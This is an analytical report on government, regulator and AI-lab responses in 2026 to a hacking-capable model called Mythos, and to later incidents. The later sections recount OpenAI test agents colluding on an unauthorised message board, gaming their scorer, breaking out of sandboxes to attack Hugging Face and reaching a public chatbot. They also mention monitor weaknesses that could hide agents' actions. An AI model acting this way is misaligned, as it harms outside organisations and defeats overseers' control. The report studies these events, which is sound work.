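Scott Bessent, the US Treasury secretary, acted on Mythos before outsiders had published any tests of it. On 7 April 2026, the day Anthropic announced the model, he and Jerome Powell, then chair of the Federal Reserve, warned the heads of several of the largest American banks about it. President Trump had revoked Biden's AI order on his first day back in office, but eight weeks after the warning he signed his own order on AI and cybersecurity. In the meantime, one of his advisers had talked about approving AI models like medicines, and Trump had called off a signing ceremony about three hours before it was due to start.

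### The meeting at the Treasury

Bloomberg's *Bessent Urgently Summons Bank CEOs Over Anthropic's New AI* (2026) names five of the chief executives: Jane Fraser of Citigroup, Ted Pick of Morgan Stanley, Brian Moynihan of Bank of America, Charlie Scharf of Wells Fargo and David Solomon of Goldman Sachs. Jamie Dimon of JPMorgan couldn't attend, but his bank was an Anthropic launch partner and presumably already knew about the model. Regulators class all the banks involved as systemically important, meaning trouble at one could spread through the financial system.

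The word "summons" probably overstates how dramatic the meeting was. Many of the bankers had come to Washington for a meeting of the Financial Services Forum, which represents the biggest lenders. The invitations went out while most of them were in the city, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *Bessent, Powell Warned Bank CEOs About Anthropic Model Risks, Sources Say* (2026). Attending therefore took little effort, so the meeting is better evidence that Bessent and Powell, who arranged it at short notice, were concerned than that the bankers were.

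The two men probably relied on what Anthropic had told the government. One of Reuters's sources said the company had briefed senior officials before the release. The public evidence that day was thin, and none of Anthropic's examples involved a financial institution. The closest was a web browser attack that let a hacker's website read data from another site, such as the victim's bank. It isn't publicly known whether any government tester had confirmed Anthropic's claims for Bessent by then.

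He and Powell already knew that hackers can hurt banks. Regulators had for years made banks hold some capital against cyberattacks and other operational failures, so Mythos added to an old concern. Powell's presence made the warning more credible. The administration was fighting Anthropic in court at the time, and people familiar with the meeting told Bloomberg that his participation showed the concern was about the financial system and unrelated to that dispute.

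Kevin Hassett, who heads the White House's National Economic Council, confirmed the meeting on Fox News and said Anthropic had agreed to hold the model back "until our officials have figured everything out". Anthropic had presented the delay as its own decision. Hassett had an obvious reason to make the government look in charge, so his remark is weak evidence that officials influenced the release.

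### What other financial authorities did

The alarm spread within days. On Friday 10 April, officials from Canada's finance ministry and central bank discussed Mythos with bank executives. The following Tuesday Andrew Bailey, the governor of the Bank of England, said in New York that Anthropic "may have found a way to crack the whole cyber risk world open". Reuters' *BoE's Bailey sees major cybersecurity risks in new Anthropic model* (2026) quotes him as saying he thought he had woken up to the news "last Friday". That was three days after Anthropic's announcement and hours after the press revealed the Treasury meeting. If he remembered the day correctly, he may have been reacting partly to the Americans' alarm. When many regulators worry after hearing about the same company's claims, their concern does not amount to many independent assessments.

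Bailey then asked Anthropic for more information. According to CMS's *AI and Cyber Risk* (2026), a law firm's summary, the company agreed to brief members of the Financial Stability Board, an international body of finance ministries, central banks and regulators, on weaknesses that Mythos had found in the financial system's defences. The request was sensible, but the information still came from the company selling the model.

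On 22 April the Bank of England's resilience group, which brings together the British authorities, financial firms and the National Cyber Security Centre, met to discuss Mythos. It concluded that UK banks were "prepared" for the risk, according to Bloomberg's *UK Banks 'Prepared' for Mythos Risk, Industry Group Says* (2026) and Insurance Journal (2026). Bailey had sounded much more worried eight days earlier. The banks under discussion belonged to the group, and none of its members would have gained from announcing that British banks were unprepared.

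The tone changed again on 15 May, when the Bank of England, the Treasury and the Financial Conduct Authority, which regulates British financial firms, warned in a joint statement that the best AI models could already do more than a skilled practitioner, faster and at lower cost. They said firms should repair flaws faster, watch their suppliers more closely and make sure their boards understood the threat. They added in a footnote that the statement wasn't meant to introduce new expectations, so it required nothing of firms beyond the existing rules. The comparison with a skilled practitioner went somewhat beyond what the published tests had shown, since AISI had set Mythos to attack networks that nobody was defending.

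By July the Bank of England had better evidence of AI's cyber capability than Anthropic's own claims. In the Bank's *Letter from the Governor to Dame Meg Hillier*, Bailey cited AISI's evaluation of GPT-5.5, a model from Anthropic's rival OpenAI, as evidence of a "step change in cyber capability". The Bank's *Financial Stability Report* (2026), published on 7 July, listed frontier AI as one of its main risks. According to UK Finance (2026), the banks' trade association, the Bank dated the increase in risk to the period since December 2025, though this may only be because its previous half-yearly report came out then. The Bank also confirmed that it would consult on how firms manage cyber risk, which could eventually lead to new rules.

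Australia's banking regulator, APRA, named Mythos in a letter of 30 April to the firms it supervises, though most of the letter concerned banks' own use of AI. According to the law firm Ashurst, the securities regulator, ASIC, wrote to firms on 8 May and told them to strengthen their defences at once instead of waiting for advanced AI tools to help them. "The clock is at a minute to midnight," ASIC's Constant said in Claims Journal's *Australia Regulator Calls for Urgent Cybersecurity Action to Counter Mythos* (2026). Hong Kong's monetary authority promised a new framework for testing how well banks recover from attacks and a task force of officials and firms, according to techpartner.news' *Asia regulators monitor Anthropic's Mythos for potential banking risks*.

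The European Central Bank made the firmest demand. On 7 July Claudia Buch, who chairs its supervisory board, wrote to the chief executives of the large banks it supervises. Her letter, *Addressing AI-enabled cybersecurity threats* (Buch, 2026), gave them until 31 October to submit an action plan with resources, responsibilities and deadlines. She also postponed the ECB's annual questionnaire on IT risk from September to February so that banks could concentrate on the threat, a small but real sacrifice of routine information. She didn't name Mythos, and she described a long-term shift rather than "a risk tied to any single tool", so the concern had evidently outlasted the publicity around the launch.

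The European Systemic Risk Board (ESRB), the EU body that looks for threats to the whole financial system, raised its rating of systemic cyber risk from "elevated" in March to "severe" in June, according to its *Frontier AI models could strain cyber resilience in the financial system* (2026). The two ratings are close to a before-and-after measurement of Mythos's effect. The ESRB's general board linked its July warning to frontier AI, but the war with Iran was another source of risk that spring, so Mythos may not explain the whole increase. On 31 July, the European Supervisory Authorities' *Toward a consistent and risk-based approach for ICT risks* (2026) also warned about attacks on infrastructure that many firms share.

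A supervisor who ignores a threat will face an inquiry if a bank then fails, while one who sends an unnecessary warning will mostly hear complaints. Some of this activity was therefore meant to protect officials from blame. The ECB's deadline is stronger evidence of real concern because its own supervisors now have to read the plans and follow up on them.

### A feud, a meeting and Vance's call

The White House was in an awkward position when Mythos appeared. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the Pentagon use its models for "any lawful purpose" because it wanted to exclude autonomous weapons and domestic surveillance. The Pentagon responded by declaring the company a supply chain risk, a label it usually applies to foreign adversaries. According to Axios' *Washington has a new Anthropic problem* (2026), the White House considered an order to remove Anthropic from government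 systems entirely.

On 17 April Bessent and Susie Wiles, the White House chief of staff, met Dario Amodei. Both sides tried to keep Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon separate from its other dealings with the government. A Trump adviser told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that Wiles was there to hear Amodei out and "determine what is bullsh-t", so officials had at least considered that the company might be exaggerating. The Treasury and other agencies had also asked to join the organisations with access to Mythos.

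Vice President JD Vance held a call the same month with Amodei, Sam Altman of OpenAI, Elon Musk, Sundar Pichai of Google and Satya Nadella of Microsoft. The Wall Street Journal reported on the call in early May, in an article that SarkariForms reposted as *How Anthropic's Mythos threw the White House AI strategy into chaos*. People familiar with the call said Vance was alarmed that models like Mythos could attack small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, which local governments weren't equipped to protect. "We all need to work together on this," he told the executives.

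A White House briefing before the call had helped alarm Vance, according to the Journal. The Journal didn't report who gave the briefing or whether anyone outside Anthropic had checked its contents. Its sources are also unnamed, and their interests are unknown. But several competing companies were on the call, as were Bessent and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, so someone would probably have quickly denied an invented story.

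Vance had already read *AI 2027*, and even his Paris speech had left some room for safety concerns. But in April 2026 he spoke about a kind of attack that already happens, against familiar victims. A politician who distrusts talk of runaway machines can easily picture a hospital whose computers have stopped working. Nothing in the account suggests that he had become more worried about loss of control.

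The White House asked Anthropic to postpone giving more organisations access to Mythos. Platformer put the planned expansion at roughly 50 to 120 companies and reported that officials considered the expansion a security risk. They also worried that Anthropic didn't have enough computing power to serve government customers as well, which Anthropic denied. The National Security Agency was meanwhile using Mythos to look for flaws in Microsoft's products.

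### "Just like an FDA drug"

In the first week of May the administration seemed ready to oversee new AI models much more closely. On Monday the New York Times reported that the administration was discussing an executive order on oversight of new models, possibly including a formal government review. On Tuesday the Commerce Department announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to test their most powerful models, according to Axios' *New frontier of AI forces Trump's heavy hand* (2026). On Wednesday, 6 May, Hassett said officials were studying an order under which risky models would reach the public only "after they've been proven safe, just like an FDA drug", as quoted in Bloomberg's *White House Prepares Order to Boost AI Security, Hassett Says* (2026).

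The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can keep a medicine off the American market until its maker has shown that it works and is reasonably safe. A similar rule for AI would have gone far beyond anything Biden had ordered.

Other officials disowned the idea almost at once. Wiles wrote that day that the White House would empower "America's great innovators, not bureaucracy", and Hassett himself later told CNBC that nobody wanted a giant new bureaucracy to approve AI. He had said only that officials were "studying, possibly" such an order, so he may have been thinking aloud. Axios' *AI executive action stalled by infighting* describes another dispute over whether the Commerce Department or the national security agencies should do the testing. Within days of CAISI, Commerce's testing centre, publicising the new agreements, its staff were told without explanation to take the web page down.

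David Sacks, who had left his post as the White House's AI adviser but still co-chaired a council advising the president, was the best-known opponent of a strict order. On his podcast he complained that people were treating Mythos as "some existential threat". But he told Fox Business that Chinese models would have advanced hacking abilities within about six months and that the country needed to "harden our systems" now. Six months earlier he had been attacking a "Doomer Industrial Complex", but by May he accepted that the hacking capability was real.

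### The cancelled signing

The White House invited the heads of the leading AI companies to watch Trump sign the order on Thursday 21 May. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), the White House cancelled the ceremony about three hours before it was due to start, when some executives were already on their way.

Musk, Sacks and Meta's Mark Zuckerberg had spoken to Trump between Wednesday night and Thursday morning, according to Axios' *Anti-"doomer" feedback derails Trump's AI executive order*. Sacks reportedly argued that companies were already cooperating, that reviews could help China catch up, and that a voluntary scheme might one day become compulsory. It is less clear what Zuckerberg and Musk said, because neither Meta nor xAI responded when Axios asked about the calls. The headline of Kahn (2026), *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an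 AI executive order*, attributes the reversal to the businessmen.

Trump's explanation matched Sacks's argument. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects" of the order and didn't want to endanger America's lead over China. One of Axios's sources said that Trump "just hates regulation" and that the order was "just something doomers wanted".

A less flattering explanation is that Trump may have wanted more senior executives in the photograph. Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet* cites a Politico report that the most senior executives couldn't come at such short notice and planned to send deputies. Ars Technica's *Trump plan to test AI models has a problem* (2026) reports that several of the absent chief executives signalled their support. If the guest list had been the only problem, Trump could have signed the same text later. He signed a slightly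 different one in private twelve days later, which suggests that the objections mattered at least a little.

Besides Sacks and the businessmen, Steve Bannon, Trump's former strategist, and more than 60 other conservative figures were lobbying. A few days before the ceremony they had written to ask for mandatory testing of advanced models, which was much more than the order offered.

### The May draft and the order of 2 June

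The draft leaked after the cancellation, and Gizmodo printed it in full. The signed text is Executive Order 14409, the White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026). Both versions call a model a "covered frontier model" if its hacking abilities exceed a threshold the government sets.

| Provision | May draft | Order of 2 June |
|---|---|---|
| Early government access to a covered model | Up to 90 days before other trusted partners receive it | Up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it |
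| Who develops the test | The Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the federal cyber defence agency CISA, consulting others including the director of the standards institute NIST | The same agencies, but they consult the commerce secretary, acting through NIST's director |
| Who decides which models are covered | The NSA's director | The NSA's director |
| What the test measures | Advanced cyber capabilities | Advanced cyber capabilities |
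| Whether developers must take part | No | No |
| Mandatory licensing | Expressly ruled out | Expressly ruled out in the same words |
| Clearing house for software flaws | Treasury leads it; companies join voluntarily | Treasury leads it; companies join voluntarily |

The two texts are otherwise the same except for small changes in wording. The lobbying firm BGR's *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (2026) finds the same two notable differences and mentions that some in the industry had wanted to cut the 90 days to 14. Sean Cooksey, Vance's former counsel who is now at BGR, called the result a minor win for the industry. In his view, Sacks had won a delay, but Trump then signed "practically the same document".

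The ban on licensing was already in the May draft, so the industry did not obtain it in the last calls before the ceremony was cancelled. The May draft and the signed order both bar any "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" under the section on frontier models. Tech Policy Press' *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* points out that this explicitly rules out the "FDA for AI" that some officials had described. Sacks worried that a voluntary scheme would become compulsory, and the drafters had tried to address that worry before he called.

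The thirty days are also a maximum. A developer could offer the government a single day, or nothing, without breaking any rule. The period ends when the developer releases the model to trusted partners, which may be well before the public gets it. For Mythos, it would have ended before the first companies outside Anthropic received the model.

Cutting the period was defensible. Frazier and Rozenshtein, who supported the draft, note that companies had recently released six models in three months, so under a 90-day rule CAISI might have had to examine all six at once. AISI published a useful evaluation of Mythos in the month the model launched, so thirty days may be enough for a first test, though it leaves little time to fix any problems the testers find.

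Neither version mentions CAISI, the centre that had been signing testing agreements with the companies. The NSA's director decides on each model, which suggests that the security agencies mostly won the argument with Commerce. Adding the commerce secretary gave his department slightly more say. Because the benchmark is classified, outsiders can't judge whether it is any good. It also covers only hacking, so a model that could help someone make a biological weapon would fall outside the scheme unless it was also good at hacking.

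### After the signature

The order gave agencies until 2 July to set up the clearing house and issue new security directives for federal networks, and until 1 August to produce the benchmark and the voluntary framework. It is unclear whether they met either deadline. Trump provided no new money, so the order depends on existing appropriations. It also directs the budget office to find out whether any current grants could help.

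Critics doubted that the agencies could do the work. Ars Technica reported warnings that staff cuts had gutted the government's security teams and that the order might offer only the appearance of oversight. The Brennan Center's *Trump's Chaotic AI and Cybersecurity Policy* (2026) raised the same problem two weeks later. Judged by the resources behind it, an order that gives depleted agencies no budget shows fairly modest commitment.

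On 12 June, ten days after the signing, the administration took the much harsher step of placing two newer Anthropic models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5, under export controls, which restrict what a company may supply to foreigners. Anthropic took both models offline. Critics said the move amounted to the licensing that the order had just ruled out, according to Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* (2026).

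The White House said that Anthropic had given a foreign organisation with direct ties to the Chinese Communist Party access to its Mythos model. That would be a serious security concern if true. But Axios' *They screwed us* (2026) also describes personal clashes between the company and the administration, and one source complained that "they just speak in different languages". Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reports that Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, signed the letter that set off the confrontation. By October Anthropic was again offering a Mythos model, version 5.1, to security professionals.

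Frazier and Rozenshtein had warned in May that without a settled process, the government would improvise terms with each company separately. The June order was meant to provide that process, but it was voluntary and unfinished. Officials who wanted to stop a particular model used a power they already had.

### Did Mythos change the administration's mind?

Platformer made the strongest claim for the model's influence, writing in May, "What changed? Mythos." Its author disclosed that his fiancé works at Anthropic, which is a reason to check the claim against other accounts. Transformer's *Trump's AI executive order was inevitable* takes a similar view, arguing that sufficiently capable models will push even committed opponents of regulation into a national security response.

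The dates fit this explanation well. The administration had spent fifteen months removing AI safety measures, and within a month of the Mythos announcement it had warned the banks, called the companies together and begun work on an order. Hassett, speaking about the Treasury meeting, linked the government's precautions to Anthropic's unreleased model. The order's wording also supports the explanation, since Vance had reportedly worried about small-town banks, hospitals and water plants, and both versions direct officials to help "rural hospitals, community banks, and local utilities". The Journal described his fears about two weeks before the draft leaked, so nobody had adjusted the story to match the text. The Treasury's lead role in the clearing house, which puzzled people in the industry, probably also reflects Bessent's early involvement.

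Part of the response may have begun before Mythos. Axios' *Trump administration considering safety review for new AI models* cites a source who said a framework for testing AI was already in the works. Under that framework, the Pentagon would test models that federal, state and local governments would use, whereas the June order set out a scheme for examining models before release. The framework shows that some officials already wanted more testing, but not that the order was coming anyway. CAISI and its predecessor had also tested models voluntarily, and Biden had made companies report their own safety tests. Officials looking for a response in May therefore had several to choose from, as Kingdon would have predicted.

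Another explanation is that the government wanted Mythos for itself. The NSA was using it, the Treasury had asked for it, and some officials wanted the government to have first access to new models but no power to block their release. This undoubtedly influenced the order, which gives the government early access and a say in who else gets it. But this explanation is hard to separate from capability, because a government has little reason to want early access to a hacking tool it thinks doesn't work. China's leaders may have reacted to AlphaGo in the same way.

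The feud with the Pentagon explains less. It gave the White House a reason to want control over Anthropic, and it makes the June export controls hard to interpret. But the executive order covers every developer and places no special burden on Anthropic. Anthropic and Microsoft both welcomed it, according to reactions collected in the blog post *Trump Signs Executive Order For AI Testing*. Powell and the foreign central banks also had no part in the feud.

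The effect of voters' attitudes is harder to separate from that of Mythos. Trump's poll ratings were falling, data centres were making AI unpopular with some of his own supporters, and Bannon's letter showed that part of the movement wanted tougher rules. That pressure had been building before April and gave Trump a reason to be seen doing something. It explains the administration's first moves less well, because Bessent's meeting was private until the press found out about it, and politicians who want to please voters usually act publicly.

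Mythos therefore seems to have determined when the administration acted and why it focused on hacking, while the order's design came largely from older ideas. Bessent acted on 7 April on claims that were still mostly hype by this report's definition, but outsiders had confirmed some of them by the time Trump signed the order. Marketing alone did not produce the order, though officials started acting before they had proof.

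Vinsel's criti-hype theory still explains part of what happened here. Anthropic briefed the officials who then raised the alarm, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* observes that AI companies, rather than the federal government, were shaping the policy debate at the highest levels. But the companies wanted different things. Anthropic had long asked for federal safeguards, Musk and Zuckerberg spoke to Trump by phone just before he called off the signing, and some in the industry wanted an even shorter period of government access than Trump approved.

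### Where the concern shrank

Most coverage of the order focused on the phone calls of 20 and 21 May. Judging by the texts, supporters of oversight lost twelve days and two-thirds of the access period because of those calls. The larger retreat came earlier, in the two weeks between Hassett's remark about drugs and the draft with its ban on licensing, when the idea that developers should have to prove a model safe disappeared from the plan. Hassett may have spoken only for himself, however, in which case that idea may never have been part of the plan and the administration retreated less than it appeared.

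The parts of the plan that required nothing of AI developers did not change. Trump told federal agencies to strengthen their own networks, hire more security staff and help hospitals and small banks, and hardly anyone objected. Financial regulators also directed their demands at banks. In both cases, the potential victims of an attack had to act, while AI developers could choose whether to cooperate.

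Legal powers partly explain this. The ECB could order action plans within three months because the EU already had supervisors who knew each bank and a law on the digital resilience of financial firms. No American agency had a comparable relationship with AI developers, and Congress had passed no law to create one. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, responded to the order by saying it was now Congress's turn.

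Biden's order had at least made some developers report their test results. Trump signed his order when models were far better at hacking, yet it doesn't require developers to report anything.

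## The heads of AI companies after their own agents broke into other systems

Trump's order of June 2026 left AI developers free to decide how careful to be. Less than six weeks later, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into another company's computers, and by mid-September the heads of the four biggest AI laboratories were saying that AI development should slow down. OpenAI and Anthropic also held back training runs, which was a bigger sacrifice than making speeches. But they had something to gain from looking responsible, and most of what the public knows about the pauses comes from the companies.

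### Before the break-ins

Dario Amodei of Anthropic didn't need an incident to worry about AI. In January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a long essay on its dangers. According to Axios' *Anthropic's warning to the world* (2026), he warned of a "real danger" that superhuman AI would do civilisation-level damage unless people intervened quickly and intelligently. In *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei's 20,000-word essay on how AI 'will test' humanity*, Kahn (2026) thought the essay's remedies were more worth reading than its warnings.

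A month later Anthropic withdrew its most demanding promise, which was to pause training if its models became more capable than it could control. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) mentions that the change came in a February update to Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, which contains its safety commitments. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In June, Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic wrote that the world should keep the option of slowing down. But *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a sceptical blog post on techtrenches.dev, points out that the company would pause only if its leading competitors verifiably did the same.

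These positions are compatible by the same reasoning Vance had applied to China, since a company that stops alone doesn't stop its rivals. Still, by the spring of 2026 one of the industry's most worried chief executives had decided that worry wasn't enough reason to stop alone.

OpenAI still had a rule like the one Anthropic had dropped. Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that OpenAI's Preparedness Framework committed the company to pausing development if a model posed a "Critical" cybersecurity risk. No model had yet reached that level.

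### What the agents did

On 16 July Hugging Face, which runs a website where developers share AI models and data, disclosed that an autonomous AI agent had broken into its systems. It said it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement without knowing who was responsible. Five days later OpenAI announced that its own models had done it, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

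OpenAI had been testing how well several models could hack, in environments that should have kept them off the internet and away from each other. Many of the test problems were extremely hard, and some may have had no solution. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) explains that the agents rarely gave up and began looking for answers on other people's systems.

Two researchers from METR, the non-profit that measures time horizons, and one from Redwood Research spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices examining the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) found that about 1,200 agents had used an unauthorised message board to help each other cheat, and that about 700 of them joined the attack on Hugging Face. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the findings,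 the most common motive was to learn how the test was scored so that they could trick the scorer. Most already had the right answer and wrongly believed that they would lose credit for having cheated. Some agents refused to take part.

The public evidence about this incident is firmer than the evidence about GTG-1002, the espionage campaign that only Anthropic described. The victim published its own account before it knew who was responsible. The investigators read about 1,300 transcripts and took no payment. However, OpenAI supplied the transcripts, and the agreed scope of the investigation excluded the quality of OpenAI's safeguards and its handling of the incident.

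The agents obtained limited private data, and nobody was hurt. OpenAI's staff could stop the agents once they knew what was happening, so the incident was not a full loss of control. But by then the agents had been attacking other systems for more than a week without any person telling them to.

OpenAI could have recognised the danger earlier. One of its teams saw agents using a message board and reaching the internet in late May, but the managers who handled a related security problem on 5 July didn't grasp what this meant. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed and failed to act on several such signs. OpenAI had a demonstration of the danger on its own computers for about six weeks, and it has not described any slowdown in training from that period. It treated the behaviour as urgent only after it reached somebody else's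 network, which is roughly what one would expect from Birkland's work on focusing events.

Anthropic also disclosed, on 30 July, that its models had breached three organisations during tests the company had set up incorrectly, Anadolu Agency reported. Several other AI companies have disclosed incidents, according to the Los Angeles Times' *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed U.S. government sites* (2026). By late October OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations about unauthorised activity by its agents.

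### What their leaders said

On 12 September, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that companies must improve their models more slowly. He had been convinced by AI's much faster progress since about the summer, which he attributed mainly to AI systems helping to build their successors, and by the Hugging Face incident. He feared that within six to twelve months a more capable swarm of agents that behaved no better could take over the entire internet and do hundreds of billions of dollars of damage.

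Amodei named his reasons within two months of the incident, whereas Kissinger wrote about his AlphaGo lecture three years afterwards. Anyone can also read the investigation Amodei relied on. Although he extrapolated from a real event, his forecast was hype by the definition used here because nobody can test it in advance.

The incident seems to have changed his mind about how fast AI should be developed rather than how dangerous it is, since he had already been warning of catastrophe in January. He said he had seen little sense in a pause when campaigners asked for one in 2023 because the models of that time were too weak for anyone to learn much from them about controlling dangerous ones. He compared studying them for that purpose to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks researchers could now learn a great deal if they had an extra year or two.

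Anthropic committed to only one part of Amodei's plan: letting outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The rest would require an agreement on limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an understanding with authoritarian governments. He acknowledged that some coordination between companies would be legally difficult without government support, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals.

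Within nine hours, the four biggest laboratories had endorsed a slower pace, according to *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026). Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match the commitment on evaluators, Elon Musk posted "Dario is right", which committed him to nothing, and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also gave his support. The essay can't have converted Altman, because he had already said on a podcast on 28 July that OpenAI might need to pace AI development, according to Forkast. *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (ABC News, 2026) noted that putting the agreement into practice would be harder, and *Inside Anthropic and OpenAI's Move to Slow AI* (Cheng, 2026) noted that other forces were still pushing for acceleration.

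Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, who had phoned Trump shortly before the cancelled signing in May, was less keen. ETV Bharat reported that on 15 September he implied an industry-wide slowdown wasn't necessary, and cited Meta's own delay of a Muse model over safety and security concerns. That delay was at least an action, and Musk had offered none. Zuckerberg's view has some merit, because companies wouldn't need to coordinate if each held back the products that weren't ready. But competition makes them reluctant to hold back, which is why Anthropic had weakened its pledge in February.

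Employees were also pressing for a slowdown, in an open letter titled *Pacing the Frontier*. Amodei's essay links to the letter where he introduces the phrase. It's hard to say how much the letter influenced him, or whether he welcomed it as support for something he already wanted to do. Staff do have some power over these companies, because experienced AI researchers can easily find work elsewhere.

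Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, describes using this power on his rivals. He asks recruits who joined because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in the practice. thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, suspects that some candidates cite such practices mainly because they want the job. The same pressure must apply to Anthropic, which would find it harder to recruit if it lost its reputation for caution.

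### What they stopped

Most of the pauses affected reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives rewards for doing them well. Anthropic's latest delay affects pretraining, the long and expensive first stage of training, in which a model gains its basic abilities.

| Company and time | What it held back | What continued | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, summer 2026 | Reinforcement learning on its latest models meant for release, for two weeks | Smaller training runs, other research and customer products | Training resumed in stages; the largest planned run began again on 28 August |
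| OpenAI, August 2026 | Parts of the development and release of its Astra model | Some Astra training and tests under stricter security | OpenAI judged Astra safe enough to release on 1 September |
| OpenAI, September 2026 | Training, evaluation and tool use for its most capable models | Work on less capable models | Training resumed on 1 October |
| Anthropic, November 2026 | Pretraining of its next model, for at least six weeks | Smaller-scale research and product releases | Anthropic plans to start in January 2027 |

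OpenAI announced its two-week pause on 18 August. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the Hugging Face incident and to early evidence that Astra might reach the Critical level. On the day of the announcement, company representatives told reporters that the new safeguards were "not a direct reaction to Hugging Face specifically", according to Fortune. But two weeks later, OpenAI wrote that it had paused after the incident to make its training systems more secure. The incident was evidently one cause, even if OpenAI preferred to present the measures as part of a longer plan.

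OpenAI described the cost as great but gave no figure. Experts told Fortune that the computing power for investigating the hack had probably cost between $4 million and $15 million, which isn't much for one of the largest AI companies. OpenAI's new monitoring is a larger and continuing cost. The company estimates that it adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power needed to run the models it monitors.

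OpenAI kept a lot of discretion over the release of Astra. It set the threshold for the Critical level, judged its own safeguards and stood to earn money from the release. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI said on 7 August that it couldn't rule out the Critical level for Astra. On 1 September, in *Path to Astra* (2026), it confirmed that the model had reached that level and declared the safeguards good enough for release. OpenAI's published test results were mixed. In an exercise based on the Hugging Face incident, Astra never tried to attack systems outside its task, while an older model, GPT-5.6 Sol, did so 56 per cent of the time. But when testers tried to trick Astra into helping with forbidden hacking, it refused only 91.5 per cent of the requests.

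On 20 September an agent in another training run got round OpenAI's restrictions and reached a public chatbot. OpenAI stopped that run and "subsequently" decided to pause the rest, according to its explanation quoted in IANS's *OpenAI pauses training, evaluation of top AI models*. OpenAI also gave up training the model involved. The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* uses OpenAI's figure of eleven days, which fits only if the count starts on 20 September. According to an Associated Press report in the Los Angeles Times, OpenAI decided to halt development hours after a disclosure on Friday 25 September. If that is right, the wider pause lasted about six days.

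OpenAI used the pause in training to have its strongest models attack its own defences, according to its *Securing our frontier model training environment*, published on 23 October. The models found new ways out, which OpenAI says it repaired before training resumed. On 22 October, METR and Redwood had reported weaknesses from an earlier pilot review, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of actions from the monitors. OpenAI told them it had patched everything that affected its production safeguards, but they hadn't verified the fixes, according to The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026).

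Reuters reported in late September, citing the Wall Street Journal, that OpenAI had also shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model didn't reliably stay within its authorised scope in internal tests.

Anthropic's delay is different because no incident led to it. Amodei wrote that the company wanted better security for its model weights (the files that make up a trained model) and better evidence of good behaviour before it trained the next generation, in a passage reposted in StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026). He called six weeks very substantial in a race where leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. UA.News' *A six-week pause and a "cap" on superintelligence* (2026) reports that dozens of engineers had moved from improving capabilities to safety and security work, and that more than 100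 other employees were following. Anthropic will also wait 14 days before using a new frontier model in research to make later models more capable.

Amodei still rejects a general pause as "both infeasible and undesirable". Others who worry about AI think he is far too timid. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown. The United States isn't many years ahead of China, so he wants an immediate pause in research and a serious attempt at an international deal. By his standard, a six-week delay is close to nothing. But the delay is stronger evidence of what Amodei believes than its length suggests, because nine months earlier his company had given up the promise that might have forced it to pause.

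### The listing on the stock exchange

Anthropic's warnings repeatedly coincided with its plans to sell shares. It reportedly filed confidentially for a listing at the start of June, three days before it published its conditional offer to pause. According to an analysis from Fudan University in Shanghai, the timing led observers to connect its talk of safety with its valuation. The shares began trading on 19 November, after a sale that raised $81.3 billion, and Amodei announced the training delay eleven days later.

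techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* makes the case against taking the delay at face value. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original date, and nobody outside will see the training begin. New Anthropic models had gone on sale ten days before the listing, so the company postponed something customers couldn't see and delivered what they would pay for. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, treated the delay as news, but Anthropic had already disclosed it in the prospectus it filed on 26 October. On the day of the essay the shares rose about 7 per cent.

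Some of this evidence also favors Anthropic. The prospectus listed the delay among the risks to investors and warned that safety measures could slow the company's progress and reduce revenue. A false statement there could bring a lawsuit, so even the blogger believes that the company moved something. He also concedes that index funds had to buy the shares that day, which makes the rise hard to interpret. Amodei had been working on AI's risks since 2016, so the marketing theory can't explain why he was originally worried.

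The theory explains OpenAI's behavior in July less well. Announcing that its agents could break into another company may impress some investors, as Vinsel would expect. But OpenAI also had to admit that it had missed warnings for weeks and had not used its monitors on the tests that went wrong, which was bad publicity.

### Which actions need belief to explain them

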